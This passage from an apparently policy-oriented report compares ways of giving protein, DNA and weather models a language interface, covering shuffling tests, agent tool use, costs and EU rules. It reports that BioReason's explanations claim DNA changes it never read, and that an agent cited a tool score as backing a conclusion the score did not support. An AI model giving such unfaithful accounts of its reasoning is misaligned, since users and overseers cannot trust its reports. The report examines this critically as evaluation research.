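Their method treats the known pairs as landmarks. It describes each new molecule x by how similar it is to each of the N landmark molecules:

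φ(x) = [sim(x, x₁), …, sim(x, x_N)]

The method describes each molecule by its similarity to N landmark molecules, and each text by its similarity to the N texts paired with them. The two models use unrelated numbers, but the resulting lists are comparable because each position refers to the same landmark pair in both. The method then matches a large collection of unpaired molecules to a large collection of unpaired texts, all at once. Every text must receive an equal share of the matches, which stops a few vague descriptions from being matched to most of the molecules. Finally, the method trains two small layers to reproduce the matches, so that the system can handle new items without the landmarks.

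Kordes and Dorent compared this method with others, giving each method 500 pairs. The molecule encoder had learned from chemical notation, and both encoders stayed frozen. The system had to find the right description among 400, so random guessing would succeed 0.25% of the time.

| Method | Photographs, right caption first | Molecules, right description first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the pairs alone | 22% | 16% |
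| SUE | 8% | 3% |
| SOTAlign | 36% | 20% |
| Kordes and Dorent | 37% | 22% |

The two best methods learn from unpaired data as well as paired data. *SOTAlign* (2026) first fits a simple linear connection to the pairs and then refines it on the unpaired items. Kordes and Dorent's method ranked the right description for a molecule in the top ten 63% of the time.

A company with a new instrument could afford 500 descriptions, since a specialist who spent an hour on each could write them in about three months. But a system that picks the wrong description 78% of the time, from a list of only 400, is not yet a usable interface. More pairs help a lot. With about 8,000 pairs, the right caption for a photograph was in the top ten roughly 90% of the time, and adding unpaired data made almost no difference.

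Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, aligned image and text representations without any image-text pairs. Their method sorts the images and the texts into 30 groups each, then looks for the pairing of image groups with text groups that best preserves which groups are close together and which are far apart. It uses this rough match to rotate one set of representations onto the other, then improves the fit step by step.

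On average, 15% of the wrong captions ranked above the right one, compared with 50% for guessing and 0.06% for CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs. In the test of 40,504 images, that puts the right caption at about position 6,200. The match is still good enough to recognise broad categories, as the best combination of models sorted photographs into ten classes with 80% accuracy.

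The same match can also steer a generator. Schnaus and colleagues trained an image generator without any text, then fed it captions that their method had converted into image representations. With no pairs, it usually produced the right kind of scene, and up to 100 pairs improved the details. Language is the input here, as in Prompteina, rather than the output, but the result suggests that a developer could add rough text control to a scientific generator with almost no paired data.

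The result depends heavily on the method and the models. Kordes and Dorent also tested smaller encoders with older methods that use no pairs, and those methods did little better than guessing.

### Do separately trained models learn similar representations?

Matching without pairs can only work if the two models already represent the world in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that AI models increasingly do, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) lists three reasons why it might be true. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so fewer are possible for models that can do more. Larger models are more likely to find a representation that works for all their tasks. Training also favours simple solutions, which narrows the range further.

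If this held strongly for scientific models, the shortage of paired data would hardly matter, because a language model's representations would already resemble those of a protein or weather model. For photographs, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that image and language models become more alike as language models improve, provided the captions are clean and informative, but remain much less alike than two models trained on the same kind of data.

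The answer also depends on how researchers measure similarity. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports that the hypothesis gets limited support from measures of overall arrangement but is supported by measures of which items are close neighbours. Schnaus and colleagues found that broad groups matched better across models than the items within each group. Both findings can be right, because the first is mostly about whether models become more alike as they grow and the second is mostly about how alike they are now.

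The most favourable evidence from science comes from *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins and found that models trained on different kinds of data had similar representations. Protein sequence models and protein structure models were nearly twice as alike as the most similar small-molecule models.

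This does not show that protein models resemble language models. A sequence and a structure are two descriptions of the same molecule, and neither is in words. Edamadaka and colleagues found that language models resembled chemistry models only when given molecules in chemical notation. Similarity can also be a bad sign. On structures very different from their training data, nearly all the models produced almost the same representation, which contained little information. A language interface could not recover details that the encoder did not represent.

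Schnaus and colleagues tested their method on 14 pairs of data types, most of them scientific. It worked best on closely related types, such as two measurements of the same cells or brain scans from two people. It did no better than guessing on six pairs, including galaxy images with spectra and mass spectra with molecules. The six also included recordings of brain activity with words, the only pair that joined a scientific measurement to text. That test used only 149 words, so it is weak evidence by itself.

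None of these comparisons included a weather model, and none paired a protein sequence model with written descriptions. Making those two comparisons would take few resources. Schnaus and colleagues could use a standard similarity measure to largely predict where their method would work, and that measure needs some matched examples but no training. The Shipping Forecast project already has about 1,500 pairs of weather fields and text, enough for a first test with an AI forecasting model.

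## Tests of whether the answers depend on the scientific model

A system can write fluently about a protein without using the protein model attached to it. Language models learn a lot of biology from text, and many test questions contain hints. If the protein model adds nothing to the answers, the system is working only as a language model, and the low costs reported above are a poor guide to the cost of a working interface.

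### Six systems and four tests

Fang, Fesser and colleagues checked six systems for this problem in *When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (2026). Four of the six authors had also worked on the training experiments in the previous section. They used four tests:

- They shuffled the letters of a DNA or protein sequence before the encoder read it, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the score stays the same, the sequence was not contributing.
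- They combined the representation of one gene, protein or cell with text about another, and recorded which of the two the answer matched. Both halves are natural inputs, whereas a shuffled sequence is unlike anything in the encoder's training.
- They trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, on the encoder's representations. If a probe succeeds, the representations contain information about the answer.
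- They compared statements in the systems' written reasoning with the data the systems had received.

| System | Scientific input | Text supplied with it | Score before and after shuffling | Answer in conflicts followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioReason | DNA, through Evo 2 | Gene and pathway | 0.847 to 0.847 | The text, 97.9% |
| BioReason-Pro | Protein, through ESM3 | Predicted functions, known domains | 0.855 to 0.856 | The text, 99.7% |
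| ChatNT | DNA, through Nucleotide Transformer | None | 0.988 to 0.502 | Not tested |
| Prot2Text-V2 | Protein, through ESM-2 | Name and species | Fell by 0.177 with the text removed | The sequence, 97.0% |
| Cell2Sentence-Scale | Cell, as a ranked list of gene names | None | 0.446 to 0.351 | The gene list, 93.7% |
| CellWhisperer | Cell, through Geneformer | None | 0.98 to 0.53 | The representation, 96.1% |

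The scores measure different things, so comparisons between rows mean little. ChatNT's score is for splice donors, the sites where a cell starts cutting a section out of a gene's message, and CellWhisperer's is for one of five collections of cells. Cell2Sentence-Scale has no encoder and reads gene names as ordinary text. CellWhisperer has an encoder, and Tsou and colleagues described its language model as receiving only text, but the released version that Fang and colleagues ran uses a projection layer to convert each cell's representation into eight input positions.

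ChatNT's drop to 0.502 is what a working interface should produce. Half of the original sequences contained a splice donor site. Shuffling a sequence would usually destroy this site, so a system that reads the DNA would almost always answer "no" and match about half of the original labels.

BioReason's accuracy barely changed, but 101 of its 1,449 answers did change. Of these, 35 went from right to wrong, 36 from wrong to right, and 30 from one wrong disease to another. Running an identical prompt twice gave the same answers, so the DNA was affecting the language model's output without making it more accurate. BioReason-Pro listed different functions for 47% of 14,102 human proteins after shuffling, and about as many lists improved as got worse. Both systems would pass a test that checked only whether the output responds to the sequence.

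BioReason-Pro's answers depend on text that comes partly from GO-GPT, a separate model that predicts a protein's functions from its sequence. Fang and colleagues shuffled only the copy of the sequence that went to ESM3, so GO-GPT still received the original. GO-GPT, a scientific model, therefore shapes BioReason-Pro's answers through text, while the trained connection to ESM3 adds almost nothing to them.

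### Did the encoders contain the answer?

An encoder might contribute nothing to the answers because its representations lack useful information. Fang and colleagues tested this for BioReason on 165 questions in which identical text appears with different DNA and different diseases, so the text alone cannot determine the answer. Guessing the most common disease for each text was right 70.8% of the time. A probe on Evo 2's representations was right 73.6% of the time, and 73.5% after the projection layer had converted them. The projection layer had therefore preserved the information, but the probe beat guessing from the text by only about three points, and most of that margin comes from a single gene.

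BioReason did worse than either method on these questions. Across six versions with different adapter sizes, accuracy ranged from about 42% to 58%.

The protein evidence is more convincing for some properties than for others. Fang and colleagues chose 540 proteins from families whose members differ in one property, so that knowing a protein's family does not give the answer. They measured how often a method ranks a protein with the property above a relative without it, where guessing would score 0.5. For DNA binding, a probe on the converted ESM3 representations scored 0.898 and BioReason-Pro scored 0.736. For enzyme activity, BioReason-Pro scored slightly higher than the probe, 0.729 to 0.713.

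Further training did not fix the problem. Fang and colleagues repeated the shuffling test on 42 versions of BioReason from the earlier training experiments. Accuracy varied considerably, but the more accurate versions did not consistently gain more from the real DNA. The rising scores in those experiments are therefore weak evidence that the system was learning to read DNA. The larger version of Cell2Sentence-Scale, however, did gain more from its input than the smaller one. Removing a cell's most characteristic genes lowered accuracy more than removing equally active but uninformative ones, and the difference was 0.223 with two billion parameters and 0.319 with 27 billion.

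### Written reasoning

BioReason's step-by-step explanations begin by stating which DNA letter changed into which. On 111 test questions with a single changed letter, the version trained with reinforcement learning stated this change correctly 7.2% of the time. It reported a change from T to C in every answer, even when the DNA was shuffled, so its explanations are not reliable evidence that it examined the DNA.

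BioReason-Pro's reasoning sometimes did not match its conclusion. Fang and colleagues examined 53 cases in which the list of known domains came from a different protein and implied a function that the real protein lacks. In 23 of them, the reasoning described that function, for example by mentioning a part that recognises DNA, but the final list of functions left it out.

### Why the systems differ

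Fang and colleagues point to the training prompts as a likely explanation. BioReason and BioReason-Pro always received text that helps to predict the answer. ChatNT's questions name the task but contain no information about the particular sequence. Prot2Text-V2's developers replaced the protein's name with "unknown" in 80% of training steps, and separately did the same with its species. In 64% of steps, therefore, the system's only information about the protein was its sequence.

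The training formula shows why this could matter. Training lowers the average of −log p(t | z, q), where t is the answer, q the question and z the converted DNA. The most that z can take off this average is

I(t; z | q) = H(t | q) − H(t | q, z)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. If the question already settles the disease, H(t | q) is zero and z has nothing to reduce. Once the language model has learned the link between the text and the disease, almost no correction travels back to the projection layer. This applies to 1,284 of BioReason's 1,449 questions. A table that simply lists the most common disease for each gene in the training data gets 93.2% of the test questions right.

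In 865 of the 1,159 examples, the training explanation included the changed letters, which could be found only in the DNA. But those letters were a tiny part of explanations about 2,200 characters long, so getting them wrong had little effect on the total error.

When Fang and colleagues removed the text naming the gene and pathway, or the predicted functions and domains, from the trained models' input, BioReason and BioReason-Pro still did little better with the real sequence than with a shuffled one. This suggests that the models had never learned to use the sequence.

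The explanation fits all six systems, but Fang and colleagues present it only as an observation. The systems also differ in design, task, data and size. A direct test would be to train the same system twice, once with the text always present and once with it usually hidden.

### Adding a task that needs the DNA

Fang and colleagues tried changing what BioReason learns to write. They replaced the long explanation with one line giving the position of the mutation and the DNA letters before and after it occurred, followed by the disease. They also gave extra weight to errors in this part of the output. The table shows accuracy on 145 test questions, averaged over three training runs, and how far it fell when they shuffled the DNA.

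| Training | Disease | Fall after shuffling | Changed letters | Fall after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long explanations, 2,048 letters of DNA | 0.901 | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.005 |
| Added task, 257 letters | 0.970 | 0.021 | 0.671 | 0.549 |
| Added task, 2,048 letters | 0.984 | 0.028 | 0.531 | 0.432 |
| Prediction without DNA | 0.917 | – | 0.103 | – |

The fall of 0.549 shows that the system now used Evo 2 to name the changed letters, but its disease predictions still depended very little on the DNA. They became more accurate for some other reason, perhaps because the new output was much shorter.

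Even the success with letters was narrow, because the system had mostly learned to recognise particular stretches of DNA. Most test questions involved DNA that had also appeared in training under a different question. The 257-letter version named the change correctly 69% of the time on DNA that had appeared in training, but only 15% of the time on DNA that hadn't, compared with 11% for always answering "T to C".

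Each run took a trivial amount of computation, only about 10^18 FLOP even for the version with longer sequences, if the text stayed within the 1,024-token limit of the earlier DNA experiments. More computation of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the examples did little to train the system to connect the mutation with the disease.

### Where the encoder made a large difference

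Fallahpour and colleagues also trained BioReason to classify mutations as harmful or harmless. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026), a review of where biological AI models can be relied on, compares that result with the one from the disease task. Both tasks used the same four-billion-parameter language model.

| System | Harmful or harmless | Disease |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone, given DNA as letters | 49% | 90% |
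| Evo 2 with a simple classifier | 70% | 88% |
| Language model with Nucleotide Transformer | 61% | 96% |
| Language model with Evo 2 | 80% | 95% |

Both findings can be true because the answer is easier to guess from the question in the disease task than in the mutation task. The mutation question names the gene and the chromosome, but the same gene can have both harmful and harmless mutations. Fallahpour and colleagues also tested only on chromosome 8, which they had left out of the training data, so the system could not rely on remembering which genes usually carried harmful mutations. In the disease task, every gene in the test questions had appeared in training, usually with the same disease.

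Cai and colleagues conclude that an encoder adds little when the language model can answer from what it learned from text, and that the encoder sets the limit on performance when it can't. The first claim fits both studies well. The second is too strong, because the combined system scored ten points higher than Evo 2 with a simple classifier, so the language model also contributed.

The 80% figure comes from comparing separately trained systems, which is weaker evidence than a shuffling test. Fang and colleagues did not shuffle the DNA in this task. They used versions trained by Fesser and colleagues because the original system's developers did not release its trained weights. Still, a gain of 31 points on an unseen chromosome is hard to explain unless the system was using the DNA. The five-point gain on the disease task is easier to explain in other ways. It amounts to 15 questions out of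 290, and the language model working alone had to process thousands of DNA letters as text, which may have obscured the useful part of the prompt.

Cai and colleagues also give an example in which the language model uses the scientific model as a tool, with no trained connection between them. An AI agent named the correct gene for a cholesterol-related mutation and cited a prediction from AlphaGenome, a DNA model. But AlphaGenome had scored two other genes higher, so the correct answer came from somewhere else, probably from text available to the language model.

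### Copying the nearest protein's description

Even when a system uses its encoder, a much simpler method may do as well. *Rethinking Text-based Protein Understanding* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared protein language systems with a program that finds the most similar protein in the training data and copies its description. On one collection of four tasks, the copying method averaged 66.7 for word overlap, compared with 63.4 for the best language system. On another collection, the averages were 88.2 and 62.0. The search needs no training and can make 100 million comparisons in a minute on one ordinary processor.

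The result partly reflects weaknesses in the tests. For most tasks, more than half of the test proteins had the same label as their nearest relative in the training data, so copying that label was bound to score well. Word overlap is also a poor measure of biological accuracy. Wu and colleagues give an example in which a wrong answer in the expected phrasing scores 0.83 and a correct answer in different words scores 0.27.

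They then built a harder test without the easy matches and scored only the biological terms in each answer. The score for copying fell to 11.9 on questions about protein function, below the best fine-tuned language model's 16.2. That model received proteins as letters, without an encoder, so this comparison does not show how much an encoder would help.

GPT-4.1 scored 46.6 when it received descriptions of several similar proteins, and 0.1 without them. Part of the search for similar proteins used representations from ESM-2, the scientific model. In a smaller trial, leaving out the ESM-2 part lowered the score from 56.2 to 44.8, so the answers depended on ESM-2 even though nobody had trained a connection between it and GPT-4.1.

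Pan and colleagues later found that different layers of ESM-2 work best for different kinds of question. On the harder test, searching with an average of all its layers put a matching record first 9.3% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the program that compares letters. An interface that reads only the encoder's last layer may therefore miss useful information.

### The same problem with images

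Systems that accept images have had far more development than protein interfaces, but they show similar faults. According to *MIRAGE* (2026), four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on six standard tests when they received no image. Medical tests were among the easiest to answer without one. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the model used the image, and BioReason's scores have a similar limitation.

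A system can also fail when the text contains no hints. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) used six tasks that depend mainly on vision, such as finding the point in one picture that corresponds to a marked point in another. Systems that joined an image encoder to a language model often did no better than guessing, although the encoders' representations were good enough to solve the tasks. Probes at every layer of the combined system were about as accurate as the encoder alone. Fu and colleagues therefore conclude that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret the representations. If they are right, hiding helpful text during training will not always make the answers depend on the encoder.

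Some of the lost accuracy may be easy to recover. In *Seeing but Not Believing* (2026), Liu and colleagues raised the accuracy of several families of models without any training, by highlighting the parts of the image to which the models' deeper layers already gave most weight. *Lost in the Hype* (2026), which traces visual information through medical systems layer by layer, also lists a weak image encoder among the causes of poor classification.

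The CT systems described earlier had a related problem, because a language model can produce a plausible report by writing that everything looks normal. Bumgardner and colleagues addressed this by training on abnormal findings first, which changes the order and choice of examples more than the amount of computation.

### What this adds to the cost

These tests affect which of the earlier estimates are informative. The estimate of 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP for a protein interface came from runs that used BioReason-Pro's data, so the resulting systems may use ESM3 as little as BioReason-Pro does. Fang and colleagues tested the DNA systems from the same experiments but not the protein systems.

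Prot2Text-V2 is better evidence, because it passed the tests and its developers trained it on one machine with eight A100s. Hiding the name and species adds no computation to a training step, though the system may need more steps. STELLA probably uses its encoder, ESM3, too. Its questions contain no information about the protein, so anything it gets right about a particular protein has to come through ESM3. Training STELLA took about 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP.

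A working interface therefore seems to need about as much compute as estimated earlier. Even if forcing the system to use its encoder multiplied the compute for a protein run by ten, the total would be 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, about 0.1% of the compute used to train the largest ESM3.

The data is a bigger expense, because the developer needs examples in which the text does not settle the answer. Only 11% of the BioReason disease questions meet that requirement. At the same rate, a developer who wanted 20,000 useful examples would have to start with about 176,000. The developer can avoid much of this expense by choosing a better task. The two mutation datasets that Fallahpour and colleagues used contain about 86,000 examples in total, all from public archives. Finding suitable examples would be harder for weather data or a new instrument, where paired data of any kind is already scarce.

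The developer also has to check the result, but this costs little because a shuffling test repeats the same evaluation with altered inputs. If the system fails, the developer has to redesign the data and train again, which costs more.

### Testing for general ability

The systems above answer questions about biology or images. For an exemption, it also matters whether attaching a very large scientific model could make a language model better at unrelated work, such as programming, planning or persuasion. If it did, the computation used to train the scientific model would help indicate the finished system's general abilities. Otherwise, the language model's own training would be a better guide.

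The standard design makes such a benefit unlikely. A question about a contract contains no protein or DNA, so the encoder does not run, and the answer depends only on the language model and its adapters. Any general improvement would have to come from changes to those weights during training on biological data. A developer could feed ordinary text to an encoder such as Evo 2, but Evo 2's training data contained no ordinary text. This argument does not apply if a developer retrains the scientific model itself to write, because the same weights then handle every question.

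An experiment that changed only the size of the encoder, keeping the language model, the paired data and the amount of training the same, could settle the question for the standard design. Evo 2 is well suited to this because it comes in several sizes. The comparison would also need a version trained on the same examples without an encoder, since any further training can raise or lower a language model's general scores. A version whose encoder has random weights would show whether the extra input positions alone have an effect.

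The researchers would then test every version on DNA questions, mathematics, programming and planning. In the DNA tests, they would use shuffling to confirm that the encoder is in use. If the scores outside biology rose with the encoder's size, and rose more than in the version without an encoder, the scientific model would be adding general ability. If only the DNA scores rose, it would be adding specialised knowledge.

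This would not take much computing. Running the largest Evo 2 once over all 50,083 mutations in the larger of the two datasets, with two 2,048-letter sequences for each, would take about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the ceiling for one protein run.

Fallahpour and colleagues came closest to this experiment. They compared the same language model with no encoder, with Nucleotide Transformer (500 million parameters), and with Evo 2 (about one billion). Accuracy on mutations rose from 49% to 61% to 80%. But the two encoders differ in design and training data as well as size, and all the tests were in genetics. The comparison shows that a better encoder can improve answers about DNA, but not whether it can improve answers in other fields.

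## Language interfaces that need no training

A developer can also avoid training by letting a language model call the scientific model as a tool. The language model writes a short program or a structured request, then reads the result and explains it. A language model that uses each result to choose its next step is called an agent.

### A weather question in Zephyrus

Varambally, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Zephyrus*, built an agent for questions about the weather. Its prompt contains instructions for five tools:

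- an archive of past global weather, with values every six hours on a grid of 121 by 240 points;
- a geolocator, which converts place names into grid points and back;
- Stormer, an AI forecasting model;
- a simplified physical simulator of the atmosphere, for what-if questions;
- a record of normal and extreme values for each place and time of year.

Stormer is the scientific model here, and its input and output are both numbers. The agent writes Python code, and a server runs it and returns the output or an error message. The agent can then write more code, for up to 20 rounds, or give its answer.

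One test question supplied global weather data up to 13 December 2003 and asked whether extreme weather would develop in the next 42 hours, and where. With GPT-5.2 as the language model, the agent took four rounds:

1. It ran Stormer for seven six-hour steps and searched the globe for low pressure combined with winds of at least 25 metres per second, or for winds of at least 30. The strongest wind was about 21, so it found nothing.
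2. It lowered the thresholds and searched again. The strongest wind and the lowest pressure did not occur at the same time, so it still found nothing.
3. It compared the lowest pressure with the records for that location. The forecast was 95,220 pascals, and pressure there falls below 96,839 only 1% of the time, so the agent declared a storm in the North Pacific. But when it looked up where the gales would strike, it found only sea.
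4. It checked some coordinates near the storm's path and answered that Alaska and Kamchatka were at risk.

According to a disaster database, the correct answer was a storm affecting more than 15 US states. The agent missed it because every search started from the lowest pressure on the globe, which was never in the US storm. That storm was also due 42 to 66 hours ahead, so the forecast covered only its beginning. Stormer may have predicted it, but the agent's code did not check that area.

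### Scores with and without the tools

The full test has 2,230 questions of 49 types. Easy questions involve looking up or comparing past values, such as finding which continent was warmest. Most medium questions need a forecast, and the hard ones include finding extreme weather and writing forecast reports. A 2026 revision of the paper gives results for five language models. Each model also answered the questions without tools or weather data.

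| Language model | No tools | One program, output used as the answer | Code and observation in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.6% | 57.7% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 17.0% | 58.5% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.7% | 56.0% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 13.3% | 55.4% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.4% | 51.2% | 44.2% |

Several hundred questions have yes-or-no answers, so lucky guesses raise the scores obtained without tools. On the human-written questions, few of which can be guessed, GPT-5.2 scored 9% without tools and 58% with them.

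The agents answered 76–91% of easy questions correctly, 49–64% of medium ones and 14–38% of hard ones, depending on the language model and the method. They were almost useless at predicting or detecting extreme weather and failed completely at three-month global forecasts.

Varambally and colleagues also removed the tools one at a time to test whether the answers depend on them, similar to the DNA-shuffling test of BioReason. Without Stormer, the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell from 62% to 28% on medium questions, and from 33% to zero on questions about a future value at one place. The agent was therefore using its scientific model, unlike BioReason on its disease questions.

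In another test, the researchers replaced Stormer with a tool that returned the weather that actually followed. Accuracy on medium questions rose from an average of 61% over three ordinary runs to 83%, and accuracy on hard questions rose from 26% to 35%. (The paper reports no gain on hard questions, but its baseline for this comparison has the same location scores as GPT-5-Mini and probably belongs to that model.) Better forecasts would therefore correct many of the wrong answers on medium questions, but most of those on hard questions need a language model that is better at identifying what to look for.

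### Newer language models

*Zephyrus-R1* (Yu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group a year later, compared agent-written forecasts for the United States with the National Weather Service's own text for 197 dates. The agents again received the weather that actually followed instead of a forecast, so the test measured only analysis and writing. With no extra training, GPT-5.6-Luna averaged 0.556 out of 1 and Kimi-K3 averaged 0.536. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters scored 0.506 before training on 2,608 earlier dates and 0.571 afterwards. A developer who used GPT-5.6-Luna without training it would have scored only 0.015 lower than one who used the trained Qwen model.

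These scores are rough because other language models assigned them. The strictest of these models gave GPT-5.6-Luna 0.30 for factual agreement and the most lenient gave it 0.80. Human experts also found the judging hard. Three meteorologists labelled 100 claims as supported, refuted or neither, and each pair agreed on only 46–57% of them.

Operational storm warnings are even harder. Ni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN*, tested Zephyrus and four other weather agents with three 2026 language models on tasks such as predicting a storm's path, estimating damage and deciding on a warning. Zephyrus scored between 0.27 and 0.33 out of 1. The best score, from one of their own agents, was 0.443. With Qwen3.7-Plus, giving their basic agent access to similar past cases raised its score from 0.278 to 0.441 without any training. Neither group tested the strongest language models of late 2026, so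 these results probably understate what the method can do now.

The 2026 survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* concludes that no language-model agent matches specialised weather models at numerical prediction. An agent can instead call such a model and use its forecast. This adds no forecasting skill, so a clearer warning is not evidence of a better forecast.

### Agents that call DNA and protein models

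*Paper2Agent* (Miao, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automatically connects a scientific model to a language model. The system uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to install the scientific model's software, turn its main functions into tools and test the tools until their outputs match the original outputs. AlphaGenome, one of the models it was applied to, reads up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how a mutation changes gene activity. The system built 22 tools for AlphaGenome in about three hours on a laptop, without human help.

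The resulting agent answered all 30 test questions correctly, 15 from AlphaGenome's tutorial and 15 new ones. Claude Code got 21 right when it had AlphaGenome's code but not the finished tools, so careful packaging made a large difference. The test checked only whether the agent got the same result as a person running AlphaGenome, and AlphaGenome itself may be wrong about the biology.

Agents can also combine several models. Cai and colleagues describe the Virtual Lab project, in which language-model agents used the protein models ESM and AlphaFold-Multimer and the modelling program Rosetta to refine the design of nanobodies (small antibody fragments).

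An agent with access to a tool can still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from the tool's output. In the cholesterol case mentioned earlier, Paper2Agent's AlphaGenome agent named SORT1 as the gene through which a mutation affects cholesterol, and cited AlphaGenome's score of 0.99982 for it. Two neighbouring genes, CELSR2 and PSRC1, scored higher, at 0.99998 each. The agent's other reason was that SORT1 makes a protein involved in releasing cholesterol particles, which is known from the literature.

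Miao and colleagues present this as a strength, because the agent reconsidered a published interpretation that had emphasised the other two genes. Cai and colleagues are more critical. Experiments have established that SORT1 is the right gene and show that the mutation increases its activity, but the agent reported a decrease. The agent's reasoning therefore contradicted both the experiments and AlphaGenome's ranking.

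Using outside knowledge was reasonable, since all three scores were close to the maximum and gave little basis for a choice. The mistake was presenting AlphaGenome's score as support for SORT1 over its neighbours. A reader can find this kind of mistake by comparing the answer with the tool's output. With a trained connection, finding it takes an experiment, because the connection passes along lists of numbers that nobody can read.

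### Examples in the prompt

Another method uses neither training nor a scientific model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Protein as a Second Language for LLMs*, gave a language model the unknown protein as a string of letters, along with example proteins and answers about them. They used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to turn Swiss-Prot entries into 79,926 questions and answers. For each new question, their system selects examples with a similar protein sequence and examples with text similar to the question. Ten or eleven examples worked best for standard descriptions, and three or four for open-ended questions.

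Word overlap between GPT-4o's output and the reference descriptions rose from 18 to 36 on a scale of 0 to 100. Two language models fine-tuned on proteins scored 10 and 13. On a second collection covering four protein tasks, GPT-4o's score rose only from 17 to 20.

Much of the larger gain may come from learning the expected format. The standard descriptions always list a protein's name, function, location and family in the same order. Examples chosen only for their resemblance to the question raised GPT-4o's score to 33, and adding sequence similarity as a criterion added the last three points. Examples chosen by sequence similarity alone gave a score of 28.

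An output-based exemption doesn't affect this method, which has no scientific model to exempt. The method is still a useful baseline, because a protein interface that can't beat it gains little from its encoder.

### What it costs

The training cost is zero. The developer pays for engineering once, then for computing each time someone asks a question.

Coding agents now do much of the engineering. In *ToolRosella*, Di, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried to turn 122 collections of scientific code into tools that an agent can call. They counted an attempt as a success if at least three tools worked.

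| Who did the work | Average time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex | 31.6 minutes | 90% |
| ToolRosella, with three rounds of repair | 7.2 minutes | 61% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex alone, in one attempt | About 7 minutes | 8% |

At an assumed $100 an hour, the engineers' time would cost about $53 per collection. Three quarters of ToolRosella's initial failures came from installation problems such as missing software packages, which engineers are good at solving. The engineers all used Codex, so the study does not show how long the work would have taken without AI. A very large scientific model would take longer to set up than most of these programs, unless its developer already offers it as an online service.

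Developers can also reuse this work. Since late 2024, they have had a common standard for such connections, the Model Context Protocol. Cai and colleagues compare it to USB because a scientific model packaged once in this format works with any compatible agent.

No source gives the running cost of a weather or protein question, but some report costs for similar work. *SciNav* (2026) reports about $0.01 to $1.09 per scientific programming task with GPT-4o models from 2024. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (November 2026), a test of agents that inspect and edit AI models, lists average prices per task from $0.01 with GPT-6 Luna to $4.41 with Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored best, cost $0.61. Running the scientific model may add little. A five-day run of Zephyrus's simulator takes about 25 seconds on an A100, which would cost roughly two cents even at October's H100 prices.

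At $0.61 per question, 320 to 420 questions would cost as much as renting the GPU for one of the protein fine-tuning runs described earlier. A small trained interface could be cheaper for someone with thousands of similar questions, though running it also costs money. For occasional or varied questions, tool calls are almost certainly cheaper.

The computation per question is tiny beside any training run. If a language model uses 100 billion parameters per token, and reads and writes 20,000 tokens for each question, the cost is

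2 × 10^11 × 20,000 = 4 × 10^15 FLOP.

About 32,500 such questions would use as much computation as the ceiling for one protein run, 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP.

### Finished outputs or internal representations

A tool call gives the language model only the scientific model's output, often after code has reduced it to a few numbers. A projection layer gives the language model the scientific model's internal representations, which can contain information missing from the output.

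This makes no difference when the output already answers the question. A forecast includes the wind speed at a given place and hour, and AlphaGenome gives a score for a mutation. A tool call is better in these cases because it passes the exact number to the language model. A trained weather interface would have to compress the forecast heavily and could lose that number.

The representations matter more when the normal output is of little use to a person. ESM-2 fills in hidden residues, and Evo 2 predicts the next letter of DNA. A biologist can't learn from either output what a protein does or whether a mutation is harmful. A developer can often extract this information from the representations with a simple classifier and pass the result to the language model as text. Such a classifier did better than BioReason-Pro's trained connection on DNA binding. But the classifier needs labelled examples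 and a little training, and the developer has to know in advance which property users will ask about.

A trained connection can also do better than a classifier, as BioReason's did on harmful mutations. Nobody appears to have tested the obvious alternative of giving a strong language model the classifier's result along with the question.

Tool calls are weakest when the agent does not know what to look for. The Zephyrus agent missed the American storm because its code extracted only the deepest low. A trained connection would have given the language model a compressed view of the whole forecast, in which a second storm might have stood out. The agents that Yu and colleagues tested can get some of this benefit without training by drawing weather maps and inspecting them, because their language models already accept images.

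Tool calls matter for regulation because they let an outsider add a language interface to a scientific model whose weights the developer keeps secret. Training a projection layer requires the model's internal representations, which usually means having its weights, while a tool call requires only permission to use the model. AlphaGenome's users, for example, can send requests to it online with an access key. The outsider can also switch to a better language model later without retraining anything.

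### A test applied to the scientific model alone

Stormer still produces only numbers when Zephyrus calls it, so a test of its output would give the same result before and after someone connected it to a language model. Its users, however, can now question it in English. The same would be true of the European Commission's example, a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP. A regulator would find no new weights and no added training computation. Whether the law can take the language interface into account depends on whether it applies to the scientific model or to the whole system.

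If a rule treated a scientific model with a trained connection to a language model as producing language, developers could use tool calls instead, and for many questions their users would lose little. Any user with access to the scientific model and a coding agent can also set up the tool calls without the developer, perhaps in an afternoon.

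## How rules count a scientific model once it can produce language

None of the European Commission's worked examples joins a scientific model to a language model. Whether such a system counts as general-purpose, and who has to comply if it does, depends mainly on four paragraphs of the guidelines:

- Paragraph 20 lets the Commission set its own test aside, in either direction, when a model's real generality differs from what the test indicates.
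- Paragraph 63 concerns outsiders who modify somebody else's general-purpose model. They normally become a provider, with duties of their own, only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.
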